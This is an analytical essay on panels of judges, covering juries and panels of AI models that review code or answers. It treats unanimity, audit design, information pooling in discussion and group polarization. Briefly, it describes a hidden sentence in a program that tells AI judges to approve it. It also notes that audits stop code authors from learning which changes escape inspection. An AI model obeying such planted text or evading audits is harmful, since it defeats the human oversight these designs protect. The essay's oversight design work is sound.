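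Honest judges who all believe the defendant is guilty face the same obstacle, though. Dewan proposes that the last judge deliberately vote for acquittal so that the conviction can stand. But that judge would have to give recorded reasons for an acquittal he opposes, and this requirement makes a fake dissent difficult for him as well as for a ruler.

### When should unanimity lower confidence?

Dewan's argument depends on several conditions. Someone must be able to influence all the judges at once, and must use that influence against innocent defendants as well as guilty ones. If rulers forced convictions only of guilty people, a unanimous vote would be excellent evidence of guilt. Dissent must also be hard to fake. Finally, the ruler must want complete agreement, because a ruler who controls only 13 of 23 judges can win every case while the other ten dissent freely. The vote count then looks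 ordinary, and the problem is who chose the judges.

The strength of a unanimous verdict as evidence also depends on how often honest judges agree. If the nine judges were each right 95% of the time, they would all convict a guilty defendant in 63% of trials. With the same 1% risk of control, a unanimous conviction would make guilt 98% likely. A conviction with one dissent would still be stronger evidence of guilt, but few people would reject the unanimous verdict.

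An AI panel could face a similar threat if someone hid a sentence in a program instructing any model that read it to approve the program. Suppose the trick works on all nine judges and appears only in faulty programs. If the judges are otherwise independent and 70% accurate, unanimous approval would be evidence that a program is faulty if more than about 4% of faulty programs contained the trick. With 95% accurate judges, the threshold would be about 63%.

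Unanimity should therefore lower confidence when the question is so hard that honest judges would rarely all agree, and when one person, message or instruction could have influenced them all. It should raise confidence when the question is easy, the judges worked separately and nobody could have reached all of them. Most AI panels fall between these two cases, including Kohli's nine models, which were right about 91% of the time when unanimous.

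### Agreement between AI models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how well agreement between AI models predicts that they are right. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the same problems from scratch, rather than grading someone else's work as most AI judges do. Liu used the share of models that gave the same answer as a measure of confidence.

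| Test | Most common answer right | Right when all four agreed | All four agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% of problems |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% of problems |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% of problems |

On all three tests, agreement among the four models was useful evidence that an answer was correct, but it was close to a guarantee only in mathematics, where they agreed on 85% of the problems. On the science test they agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers counted as wrong.

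Liu examined those six. Two were correct but had been marked wrong because of how the models wrote them. In the others, the models made the same mistake for the same reason. For example, all four models gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The scores on the science and knowledge tests are also low for models this strong, so the marking may have been too strict elsewhere, and the true rate of shared mistakes could be lower than the table suggests.

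Shared mistakes are more of a problem when a panel can only approve or reject. Suppose four models are each wrong 30% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, close to the average Liu measured for models from different companies. By Liu's formula, all four will be wrong on about 12% of problems, compared with under 1% if their errors were independent. On an open question, they may give different wrong answers. If each model that is wrong has a 50% chance of choosing the most common wrong answer, all four choose it in one-sixteenth of those cases, or 0.8% of all problems. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the panel is unanimously wrong on all 12%.

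A designer can reduce this risk by asking AI judges to solve the problem instead of voting on a solution. Liu tested this by having several models each write a program for the same task. Two programs counted as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. When all the programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel was split. This method only works for tasks the judges can do themselves, which excludes some of the work that most needs oversight.

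Disagreement can also show which problems merit more computation. Liu had two models answer every problem and brought in the other two only when the first two disagreed. On the mathematics test, this was as accurate as using all four models every time, but took an average of 2.2 answers per problem. The method called the extra models on 3% of primary-school maths problems and on 60% to 70% of the hardest maths and science questions. But if the first two models make the same mistake, the method doesn't call the other two.

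### An escalation rule for nine judges

In this example with invented numbers, nine AI judges each vote to approve or reject 1,000 changes to a company's software, 100 of which are faulty. The company has tested the panel on older changes that it knows to be faulty or sound, so it can estimate how often changes with a given vote count are faulty.

| Votes to approve | Sound changes | Faulty changes | Share faulty | Next step |
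|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 700 | 8 | 1% | Accept |
| 7 or 8 | 130 | 12 | 8% | Ask three different models |
| 3 to 6 | 60 | 40 | 40% | Send to a person |
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 40 | 80% | Reject, with reasons |

The company accepts a change with seven or eight votes only if all three extra models approve it, and otherwise sends it to a person. Suppose all three approve 110 of the sound changes and three of the faulty ones. The other 29 go to a person, along with the 100 that had three to six votes, so people review 129 of the 1,000 changes, including 49 faulty ones.

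The reviewers should see the judges' reasons as well as the vote count. They should also be able to run the code or ask its author for more information, as an Arizona jury can ask for more evidence. If they catch 44 of the 49 faulty changes, five get through.

In total, the company accepts 16 faulty changes: a person approved five, the extra models approved three, and all nine original judges approved eight. It also rejects ten sound changes without human review, although their authors can respond to the reasons and submit a revision.

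Perfect human reviewers would stop only five more faulty changes. Half of the remaining errors never reach them, because the panel agreed. The company could apply the Sanhedrin's rule and reject every unanimously approved change, but that would block 700 sound changes to stop eight faulty ones.

### Auditing unanimous verdicts

A better approach is to have people check a random sample of unanimous approvals. If the company audits 300 of them and about 1% are faulty, it will find three or four on average. If it finds none, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A batch of 10,000 changes would produce about 7,000 unanimous approvals, so the audit would cover only about 4% of them.

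A small audit would miss most individual faults. Its main purpose is to measure how often the panel is wrong when it agrees, which the company can't learn from the votes alone. If that rate rises after the company replaces a model or starts using the panel for a new kind of code, the company can have people review more of the unanimous cases. The audit may also find faults with a common cause, such as a type of security flaw that all nine judges overlook. The company can then check everything the panel has approved for that flaw.

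The sample has to be random because auditors who choose what looks suspicious may overlook the same things as the judges. Random selection also keeps whoever wrote the code, human or AI, from learning which changes will escape inspection. Auditors shouldn't know how the panel voted, since they might look less carefully if they knew that nine judges had approved. They also need a different way of checking, such as running the program on unusual inputs, because a person who only reads the explanation that convinced nine models may be convinced too.

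The company could audit unanimous rejections in the same way, to find out how much of the rejected work was good. It could also slip deliberately faulty changes into the panel's work and count how many get nine approvals. This costs less than a random audit because the company already knows the right answers, but it only tests for faults the company has thought of.

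## Does discussion improve a panel's judgment?

Panel members who talk before they vote can share facts that only one of them knew, which can lead the panel to the right answer even when every member started out wrong. They can also copy each other, and the panel then loses the advantage of having several independent judgments. Both sharing facts and copying make members agree more, so agreement after discussion doesn't show which one happened.

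### Three reviewers and eleven facts

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which started a field of research, explained how a group can miss the better option even though its members together know enough to choose it. One of its examples has three people, two options and eleven equally convincing facts, seven favouring option A and four favouring option B.

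Suppose three reviewers must choose between two programs, A and B. All three know every fact in favour of B and one fact in favour of A. Each also knows two more facts in favour of A that the others don't.

| Reviewer | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| First | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Second | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Third | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |

Each reviewer counts three facts for A and four for B, so an immediate vote would be unanimous for B. If they shared everything, they would count seven facts for A and four for B, and choose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because no reviewer alone can see that A is the better option.

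Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why talking may not reveal it. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. A reviewer has to hear at least two of the four facts they are missing to prefer A, and the chance of that is only 35%.

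The second reason is that people tend to argue for what they already prefer. If reviewers who prefer B are half as likely to mention a fact in favour of A, the chance falls to 11%. They spend most of the meeting telling each other facts about B that they all already knew.

Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read everything, and these groups chose A 83% of the time. In others, each member saw only two of A's good points, although the group as a whole had all eight. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion, and their members' memories of the candidates stayed as lopsided as before.

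Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled the results of 65 such studies in 2012. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, they found that groups often fail to share information that only one member has, and tend to keep the option that most members preferred at the start. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all members already knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

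Experimenters design hidden profiles to mislead every member, but most real cases are less misleading. Suppose three people each see three different clues, and each clue points to the right answer 70% of the time. If each person follows most of their own clues and the group takes a majority vote, the group is right 88% of the time. If they pool all nine clues, it is right 90% of the time. Pooling adds only two percentage points because the vote already captures most of what the members know.

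### What the first vote predicts

Real juries usually reach the verdict that most of their members initially favored. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel found that this happened in about nine trials out of ten. They concluded that deliberation reveals an outcome that is "pre-determined."

The survey of four American courts that Waters and Hans analysed gave similar figures more than thirty years later. When a large majority of jurors, such as eight of twelve, favoured conviction on the first vote, 89% of juries convicted, and 87% acquitted when a large majority favoured acquittal. Juries that started closely split were less predictable, but 80% still reached a verdict.

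Discussion may still be useful despite these figures. Hedden points out in *Should Juries Deliberate?* that nine trials in ten may be easy, with discussion making a difference in the tenth. The first vote may also come after a good deal of discussion, and so already reflect some of its effect. In Waters and Hans's survey, about 20% of jurors said they didn't lean towards either side until deliberations began, and 24% said they changed their minds during deliberations.

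The figures also don't show that discussion is useful. The initial majority prevails when it is right, but it also prevails in a hidden profile, where it is wrong. Suppose the initial majority is right in 80 trials out of 100 and discussion reverses the result in ten. The juries end up right in 90 trials if every reversal corrects a mistake, but in only 70 if every reversal replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Courts rarely learn the truth, so they can't work out from the number of reversals which of these outcomes is closer to what happened.

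### Starting with the evidence or with a vote

The verdict-driven juries in Hastie and colleagues' experiment started with a vote, and then the two sides argued. Other juries first go through the testimony and work out what probably happened.

An early public vote has two drawbacks. It gives jurors a position to defend, so they tend to start earlier on mentioning only facts that support their side. It also reveals which side is larger before anyone has heard the smaller side's reasons.

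When people announce their views one at a time, even sensible people can all reach the same wrong answer. Hedden describes a 1997 experiment by Anderson and Holt in which an urn held either two red balls and one white or two white and one red. Each person privately looked at one ball, put it back and announced a guess about which color was in the majority. If the first two people say "red", a third person who sees a white ball should still say "red", because two red balls and one white make the mostly red urn twice as likely as the other. Everyone after that should also say "red", whatever ball they see. These later guesses add no information, although they look like growing support.

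Suppose nine people do this, the two urns are equally likely, and anyone whose evidence is balanced goes by their own ball. The majority is right about 79% of the time. If the nine saw the same balls but wrote down their guesses before hearing any others, the majority would be right about 86% of the time.

Unlike participants in an urn experiment, jurors can explain their reasons as well as announce a guess. Still, Waters and Hans found that early votes were associated with unresolved disagreement. They asked jurors when their jury first voted, on a scale from 1 (right at the beginning) to 6 (only at the end). Jurors who privately agreed with the outcome averaged 3.1, those who disagreed but went along averaged 2.8, and those who hung their juries averaged 2.5.

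The connection remained after Waters and Hans allowed for jurors' views of the evidence and the law. Causation could still run the other way, since jurors who can tell that they disagree may call a vote to find out by how much. Secret ballots were also more common on juries with dissenters, more likely because juries use them in contentious cases than because secrecy caused the dissent.

### Should juries talk at all?

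Hedden argues that juries shouldn't discuss cases freely. Jurors who influence each other are no longer independent, so the Condorcet jury theorem gives no reason to trust a large jury over a small one. He adds that lone dissenters may give in to social pressure, that men and people of higher social status tend to speak more, and that discussion can strengthen a prejudice that most jurors share.

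One objection is that jurors were never independent, because they all heard the same witnesses. Hedden answers that their job is to decide whether the evidence in court proves guilt, rather than whether the defendant is guilty. On that question, jurors who don't talk can still make independent mistakes. As the jury grows, its majority becomes more likely to read the evidence correctly, even if the evidence is misleading.

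He also admits that the theorem can't settle the matter, because discussion may make each juror more accurate, and this could outweigh the loss of independence. But the gain in accuracy may have to be large. Nine independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time will be right 90% of the time by majority vote. If discussion makes all nine vote the same way, it has to raise each juror's accuracy above 90% to improve the jury's judgment.

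Jurors who already make the same mistakes lose less independence by discussing a case. In the earlier example of the lying witness, the majority of nine was right only 80% of the time, so discussion would just need to raise each juror's accuracy above that. AI judges have even less independence to lose, because their errors are so closely correlated, but it is harder to tell whether discussion would add anything to their judgment.

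In *Waiving jury deliberation*, Poama (2020) replies to Hedden and other sceptics with evidence that discussion can correct mistakes. In Hastie and colleagues' mock juries, individual jurors' recall of the testimony was 59% accurate, compared with 93% for juries after they deliberated. Other experiments found that discussion helped jurors notice flawed scientific testimony and disregard evidence the judge had ruled out.

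But Poama doesn't claim that discussion reliably works. A later study found that discussion improved recall of the important facts by only 1% and of minor ones by 6%, perhaps because the most confident jurors weren't always the most accurate. In another, discussion reduced jurors' biases when the case was very strong or very weak but increased them when it was in between. That is discouraging, because a jury's discussion is most likely to decide the outcome in those in-between cases. Poama proposes letting defendants choose whether their jury deliberates.

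### AI panels that lose facts

Researchers have started giving hidden profiles to AI models. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and reports that groups of models fail in many of the same ways as human groups. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses a control in which a single model receives all the facts at once. If that model solves the problem and the group doesn't, the group must have failed to combine what its members knew.

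In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of how this happens. They broke 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements, and a model marked the facts whose omission could change someone's judgment. Each AI agent received some of the facts about a case and a yes-or-no position on a question about it. The agents discussed the question for three rounds, and after each round another model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's statement.

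By the third round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could talk to each other. The agents' positions also moved closer together. Some loss is normal when a model restates its view several times, so Wan and colleagues also ran three rounds in which agents didn't hear from each other. On the news stories, groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts without communication, compared with 68% when they all talked to each other.

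The facts that agents kept were, on average, more general than the ones they dropped. An agent might start with a specific figure and an exception to it, and end with a broad statement that everyone could accept. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts. Using models from three companies helped more. Those groups kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for groups of different GPT versions.

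Agents may leave a fact out of their last round of messages without having ignored it, since a good summary also leaves things out. Wan and colleagues therefore tested dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, groups got 19% of these wrong. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the groups, because it includes only cases the single model got right and because the experimenters told each agent which side to start on. Still, it suggests that some of the missing facts mattered.

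A dishonest member makes a panel's judgment much worse. When one agent received false information about a news story and an opposing position, the false information appeared in 59% of the groups' final outputs. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it could read the full story. In the discussion, the honest agents had the true information between them but could not read the full story.

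### Checking an answer and finding its faults

The agents in that experiment had different facts and debated questions without a clear answer. AI judges more often all see the same piece of work and decide whether it is correct. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this setup with 16 small models that anyone can download. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and said whether the solution was right.

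The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three, deciding by majority vote, was right 89.61% of the time. The difference, about 39 of the 64,824 judgments, is too small to distinguish from chance. The top judges mostly made the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

Discussion lowered accuracy in these debates, in which three judges gave their verdicts, criticised each other's and could revise their own for up to five rounds. Every debate setup did worse than its strongest member did alone. The best panel of different models scored 3.3 points lower, perhaps partly because of its weaker members. But panels of three copies of the same model, where all members were equally strong, also lost 0.7 or 0.8 points in the best cases.

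Laddha and colleagues think the task gave the judges too little to discuss. All three could already see the answer key, so a judge who heard "incorrect" from a colleague learned mainly that the colleague disagreed. A confident but mistaken judge could then persuade one who had been right.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, got much better results on a task with more to find. Their judges looked for wrong steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each judge first worked alone, listing each faulty step with an explanation, a quotation and a severity rating. A moderator then ran a discussion of the lists, choosing who spoke and which disagreement they addressed.

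A panel of five small and medium-sized models scored 80.8 out of 100 after discussion, compared with 65.4 for its best member on its own. The score rewards catching wrong steps and leaving correct ones alone. A panel of leading models gained almost nothing, scoring 84.4 compared with 83.9 for its best member.

Discussion also beat majority voting on all six panels where Wang and colleagues compared the two, by roughly 9 to 26 points. This is weak evidence for discussion, because majority voting is a bad way to combine lists of faults. If three judges each independently have a 40% chance of spotting a fault, there is a 78% chance that at least one will spot it, but only a 35% chance that a majority will.

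It is therefore fairer to compare discussion with accepting every fault that any judge lists. Discussion did better on only four of the six panels. Most of the improvement came from pooling the judges' separate lists before any discussion.

Accepting every fault that any judge reports also means accepting false alarms. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of the correct steps, three independent judges will together object to 27% of them. Discussion can remove these false alarms, since a judge who has missed a real fault can usually check it once somebody points to the step, which is much easier than checking the bare verdict "incorrect".

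The three experiments differ in what the judges had at the start and what they had to produce.

| Experiment | What each judge had at the start | What the panel had to produce | Result of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Some of the facts and an assigned position | A view on a contested question | Critical facts disappeared and positions converged |
| Laddha and colleagues | The same solution and answer key | "Correct" or "incorrect" | Less accurate than the strongest member |
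| Wang and colleagues | The same solution and a list of faults found alone | A list of wrong steps | Far better than majority vote, but not always better than combining the lists |

The moderator may explain some of the difference too. In Wang and colleagues' system, the moderator couldn't see the mathematics problem or the solution, so that it wouldn't become an extra judge with the power to decide who spoke. They didn't test a moderator that could see both, so nobody knows how much hiding them helped. Using different models as moderator changed the two open-weight panels' scores by about three or four points.

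They also replaced the discussion with a single model that read the solution and all the lists and merged them. This scored 0.4 to 1.5 points lower than discussion on the four main panels, well within the margin of error. On a panel of three copies of one model, it cost about half as much as discussion. But the result depended more on which model did the merging, with scores varying by about six points.

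### Why the same prompt leaves little to discuss

When a nurse, a programmer and a retired police officer discuss whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice, each can tell the others something they didn't know. Three AI judges with the same prompt usually can't, because any fact one of them mentions is already available to the other two.

In the earlier example, three people each saw a different set of three clues, and pooling them made the group right 90% of the time. If three AI judges all see the same three clues and follow the majority of them, they are right 78% of the time, however long they talk. Discussion gave the people evidence they hadn't seen, but the AI judges can learn only one another's conclusions, which are based on clues they already have. Goeree and Yariv's participants benefited from chatting partly because each had a private signal to report.

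Judges given the same material can still notice different things in it. In Wang and colleagues' study, three copies of one model scored 82.3 together after discussion, 13 points more than the best copy alone. A long proof can have mistakes in many places, and each copy found some that the others had missed. By contrast, the copies in Laddha and colleagues' debates only had to compare an answer with a key.

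A designer could give AI judges different material on purpose, such as the code to one and the test results to another. This is risky, because the agents in Wan and colleagues' study had different facts and lost many of them. People inevitably know different things, but a developer can usually let every AI judge read everything. Splitting the material makes sense mainly when there is too much for one model to read carefully.

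Even when panel members know different things, they still need to use what they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When members had different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while the strangers combined their opinions. A standing panel of human reviewers whose members know each other may therefore do better than a jury of strangers when each member knows something different.

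### Write, exchange, vote

A panel can get the benefit of discussion with less copying by splitting it into stages. Members first write down their judgments independently, with the facts behind them. They then exchange the evidence and finally vote in private.

For the three reviewers choosing a program, the first stage would produce three votes for B and three lists of seven facts. Someone would then merge the lists, remove duplicates and give everyone the remaining eleven facts, without saying who preferred which program. Each reviewer would see seven facts for A and four for B, and the group would choose A without anyone having to persuade the others.

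Evidence supports each stage. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of earlier research, reports that people who try to recall relevant facts before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. Writing first also prevents the kind of chain reaction seen in the urn experiment. Wang and colleagues' judges worked alone first, and their separate lists produced most of the gain.

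Problems are most likely in the second stage. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways for groups of five AI agents to discuss the news. Agents that repeatedly pooled their views agreed more but covered a narrower range of information, while those that passed written ideas from one to the next covered more but had less in common. The study didn't measure whether either method led to better decisions, but it suggests that a panel should exchange evidence once or twice rather than continue until everyone agrees.

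The merged list should also keep each fact in its original words and note where it came from. A model asked to summarise the lists might drop the same details that Wan and colleagues' agents dropped. They suggest a shared record of the evidence, so that a fact isn't lost because nobody repeated it. The list will include any falsehood that a member contributes, so the other members need the source to check it.

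Even a complete list won't help if people read it unfairly. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that a group has to limit bias in how its members process information as well as in what they discuss. A reviewer who has already written "B" may look for reasons to dismiss the new facts about A. A panel could ask one member to argue against the leading option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. An easier remedy for an AI panel is to give the merged list to fresh copies of the judges that haven't chosen an option.

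The private final vote is meant to help people like the 269 jurors in Waters and Hans's survey who disagreed with their juries but went along with the verdict. It lets them change their minds without losing face or keep dissenting without delaying everyone else, but a persuasive majority can still convince them of something wrong.

The closest existing procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early 1950s. Members give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and estimate again. Hedden cites several studies in which it was more accurate than either free discussion or a simple average of the first estimates, and one in which it did poorly. In a variant called estimate-talk-estimate, members also discuss their reasons between the two rounds. Hedden reports that this variant has worked well in many settings, but he worries that the talking could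 bring back some of the problems of free discussion.

Before adopting the full procedure, a developer should test whether the panel needs discussion. One set of panels could vote immediately after reading the merged list, a second could discuss the list before voting, and a third could vote without seeing it. If the first two sets do equally well on cases with known answers, any improvement over the third comes from the written list, and the developer can drop the discussion.

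## Does discussion push a panel towards extremes?

Jurors who think a company behaved badly may think it behaved terribly after they deliberate. Psychologists call this group polarization: after discussion, a group moves to a more extreme position in the direction its members already favoured. This happens within a single group, whereas "polarization" in politics usually means two camps moving apart.

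It also differs from convergence, in which members' opinions move closer together. Suppose five reviewers rate how dangerous an AI output is from 0 to 10. Before discussion, their scores are 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, an average of 7.

| Scores after discussion | Average | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | Convergence only |
| 8, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 9 | Group polarization only |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Both |
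| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | Convergence, with a move towards the middle |

A panel can have good reason to become more extreme after discussion. If three reviewers start out thinking a program is as likely to be faulty as not, and each then sees different evidence that makes them 70% sure it is faulty, pooling that evidence should make them all about 93% sure. If they had all seen the same evidence, pooling it would give them no reason to become more confident. So the size of a shift matters less than whether members learned something that justified it.

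### Why groups move

An unbalanced pool of arguments can shift a group's view even when everyone is honest and open-minded. Suppose each of five reviewers knows two reasons to think an output is dangerous that no other reviewer knows, and all five know the same single reason to think it is safe. After the discussion, each reviewer knows ten reasons to think it is dangerous and still only one to think it is safe, so they become more worried. The shift is a mistake only if people outside the group knew good reasons to think the output was safe.

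Members can also change their scores without hearing a new argument, because they compare themselves with one another. A reviewer who thinks of herself as unusually careful might give an output a 7, see that most of her colleagues gave it a 7 or 8, and raise her score to 9. Others may go along with the group because they want its approval.

Both effects should be strongest among people who already agree. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an experiment in Colorado in which liberals discussed three political issues and moved further left, while conservatives moved further right. Those groups had no moderators, discussion rules or background information.

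### Ratings and dollars

A jury may order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it rather than compensate the victim. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) used more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service, and compared each jury's verdict with the median of its members' individual judgments before deliberating.

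The effect of discussion depended on how jurors expressed their judgment. When they rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is group polarization. When they chose a sum of money, the jury's award was systematically higher than the median of its members' individual awards. Schkade and colleagues call this a "severity shift" and attribute it to arguments for a higher award being more convincing than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror who wants to double the award can say that a large company would barely notice the smaller sum, but it is harder to explain why a wrongdoer should pay less.

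A rating scale limits how far such arguments can move a juror. Once a juror has given the top rating, nobody can persuade them to go higher, but there is always a larger sum of money. Jurors also have no shared sense of how much blame a dollar amount represents, so when two of them want a severe punishment, one may have $100,000 in mind and the other $10 million.

Without an upper limit, one member can also have far more influence. Suppose six jurors privately favour awards of $100,000, $200,000, $500,000, $1 million, $2 million and $20 million. Their median is $750,000, but their average is almost $4 million. A jury that took the average would award more than five times its median, even though no juror had become more severe. On a scale capped at 10, if the same jurors gave ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10, the median would be 5.5 and the average 5.8.

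So part of a severity shift could come from the way juries combine their members' numbers rather than from persuasion. Money and ratings differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the shift came from money having no upper limit. Discussion also made the awards more erratic, though taking the median of six private awards would normally make them steadier. This is a serious problem for a legal system that is supposed to treat similar cases alike.

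### Assemblies that moved towards the middle

Organised assemblies have produced much less group polarization. In a Deliberative Poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials and discusses the issues in moderated small groups. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the same questionnaire again in private. Unlike jurors, they don't have to reach a joint decision.

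The records of 21 such polls, mostly in Britain and the United States, cover 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. Groups became more extreme in only 45% of the 2,601 cases, where a case is one group's discussion of one issue. The average group moved 0.022 towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 1. Members' opinions converged in about 60% of cases, but only slightly.

Although these averages are small, the average participant's opinion changed by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. These changes mostly didn't add up to a more extreme group. Some of the drift towards the middle may be a statistical effect, since groups that score unusually high or low the first time tend to score closer to average the second time. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) adds that people seem to take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, which can rearrange opinions within a group in ways that standard measures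 miss.

America in One Room tested the method on issues that already divided the country. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. Another 844 people answered the questions twice without attending, and their opinions changed very little.

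Democrats and Republicans were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. They moved closer together on 22 of these, and on 19 the movement was statistically significant (Stanford News, 2021). The table gives each party's average support before and after the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
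| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.91 → 6.09 | 3.25 → 3.15 | 3.66 → 2.94 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The gap between the parties can shrink even when one of them becomes more extreme. On both immigration proposals, Democrats moved further from the midpoint, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved even more in the same direction. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap grew.

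The changes may not have lasted. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, participants moderated their views at first but eventually returned to their old ones. This matters less for a panel that gives its verdict right after its discussion, although that verdict may reflect the mood of the event rather than a considered change of mind.

### Which safeguards work?

A company is unlikely to bring 500 people together each time it needs to judge a chatbot's answer, so it needs to know which parts of the method prevent polarization. Fishkin and colleagues argue that balanced briefings and expert panels correct an unbalanced pool of arguments, and that private questionnaires and a ban on shows of hands reduce the pressure to match other members. This is plausible, but their experiment compared people who received every part of the method with people who received none, so it can't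 separate the effects of the parts.

A Finnish experiment in 2012 isolated the effect of the mix of opinions in a group. Researchers in Turku measured people's attitudes to immigration on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive) and left out those near the middle. They then assigned 207 participants to like-minded or mixed groups. All the groups had the same briefing, discussion rules and type of moderator, and talked for about four hours.

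Like-minded discussion didn't always push people to extremes. Groups of restrictive participants moved 0.67 points in the permissive direction. Restrictive participants in mixed groups moved much further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Permissive participants became slightly more permissive in like-minded groups and didn't change significantly in mixed ones.

People who only filled in the questionnaires also changed their views, which complicates the results. Restrictive people in this comparison group moved 0.49 points in the permissive direction, almost as much as restrictive people who talked to like-minded people. Permissive people in the comparison group became 0.51 points *less* permissive, so the like-minded permissive groups polarized more than their own small change suggests. Only five of the like-minded groups were restrictive, and the people with the strongest objections to immigration were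 less likely to turn up. Although the experiment shows that like-minded groups don't always polarize, they may still be harmful.

Organisers probably can't prevent polarisation by screening out people who are prone to extremes. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, participants who became more extreme had similar social backgrounds, knowledge and emotional profiles to those who became more moderate (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017, *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*).

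Another Finnish experiment varied how the discussion was run instead. 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language with people who shared their opinion. Some groups had a facilitator and rules for discussion, and others had neither. The groups with neither tended to polarize, and having a facilitator and rules reduced this effect.

| Safeguard | How researchers tested it | What they found |
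|---|---|---|
| Mixed membership | On its own, in the immigration experiment | Restrictive people moved much further towards the other side |
| Facilitator and discussion rules | Together, in the Swedish-language experiment | Less polarization in like-minded groups |
| Balanced briefing | Information without discussion, in some earlier Deliberative Polls | Little or no change in opinion |
| Private final answers | Only as part of the whole package | Separate effect unknown |

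The briefing result shows that reading alone changes few minds, but a briefing could still prevent polarization by giving people more arguments to discuss when they do talk. Private answers cost so little that a panel can use them without waiting for a separate test. Choosing between a facilitator and written rules is harder, because a panel may be able to afford written rules for every case but not a trained facilitator.

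### AI models that leave their starting range

A panel of AI models can also end up with a stronger opinion than any member had at the start. Suppose three models assign probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60% to the correct diagnosis. Each then looks at one other model's answer and moves halfway towards it. If the first looks at the third, the second at the first and the third at the second, their new answers are 50%, 45% and 55%.

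However many times the models repeat this averaging, none of their answers can go above 60% or below 40%, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers being averaged. The limit still applies if each model keeps giving some weight to its own first answer, because that answer was also inside the range.

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that real models often broke this limit. They gave three copies of a model a list of symptoms and asked for the five most likely diseases, with probabilities. In each of five further rounds, every copy saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, with the explanations for both, and could revise its answer. They ran 90 discussions, covering ten cases three times with each of three models.

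| Model | Runs in which a copy went more than 10 points above the highest starting probability for the correct disease | Runs in which the group's final answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 57% |

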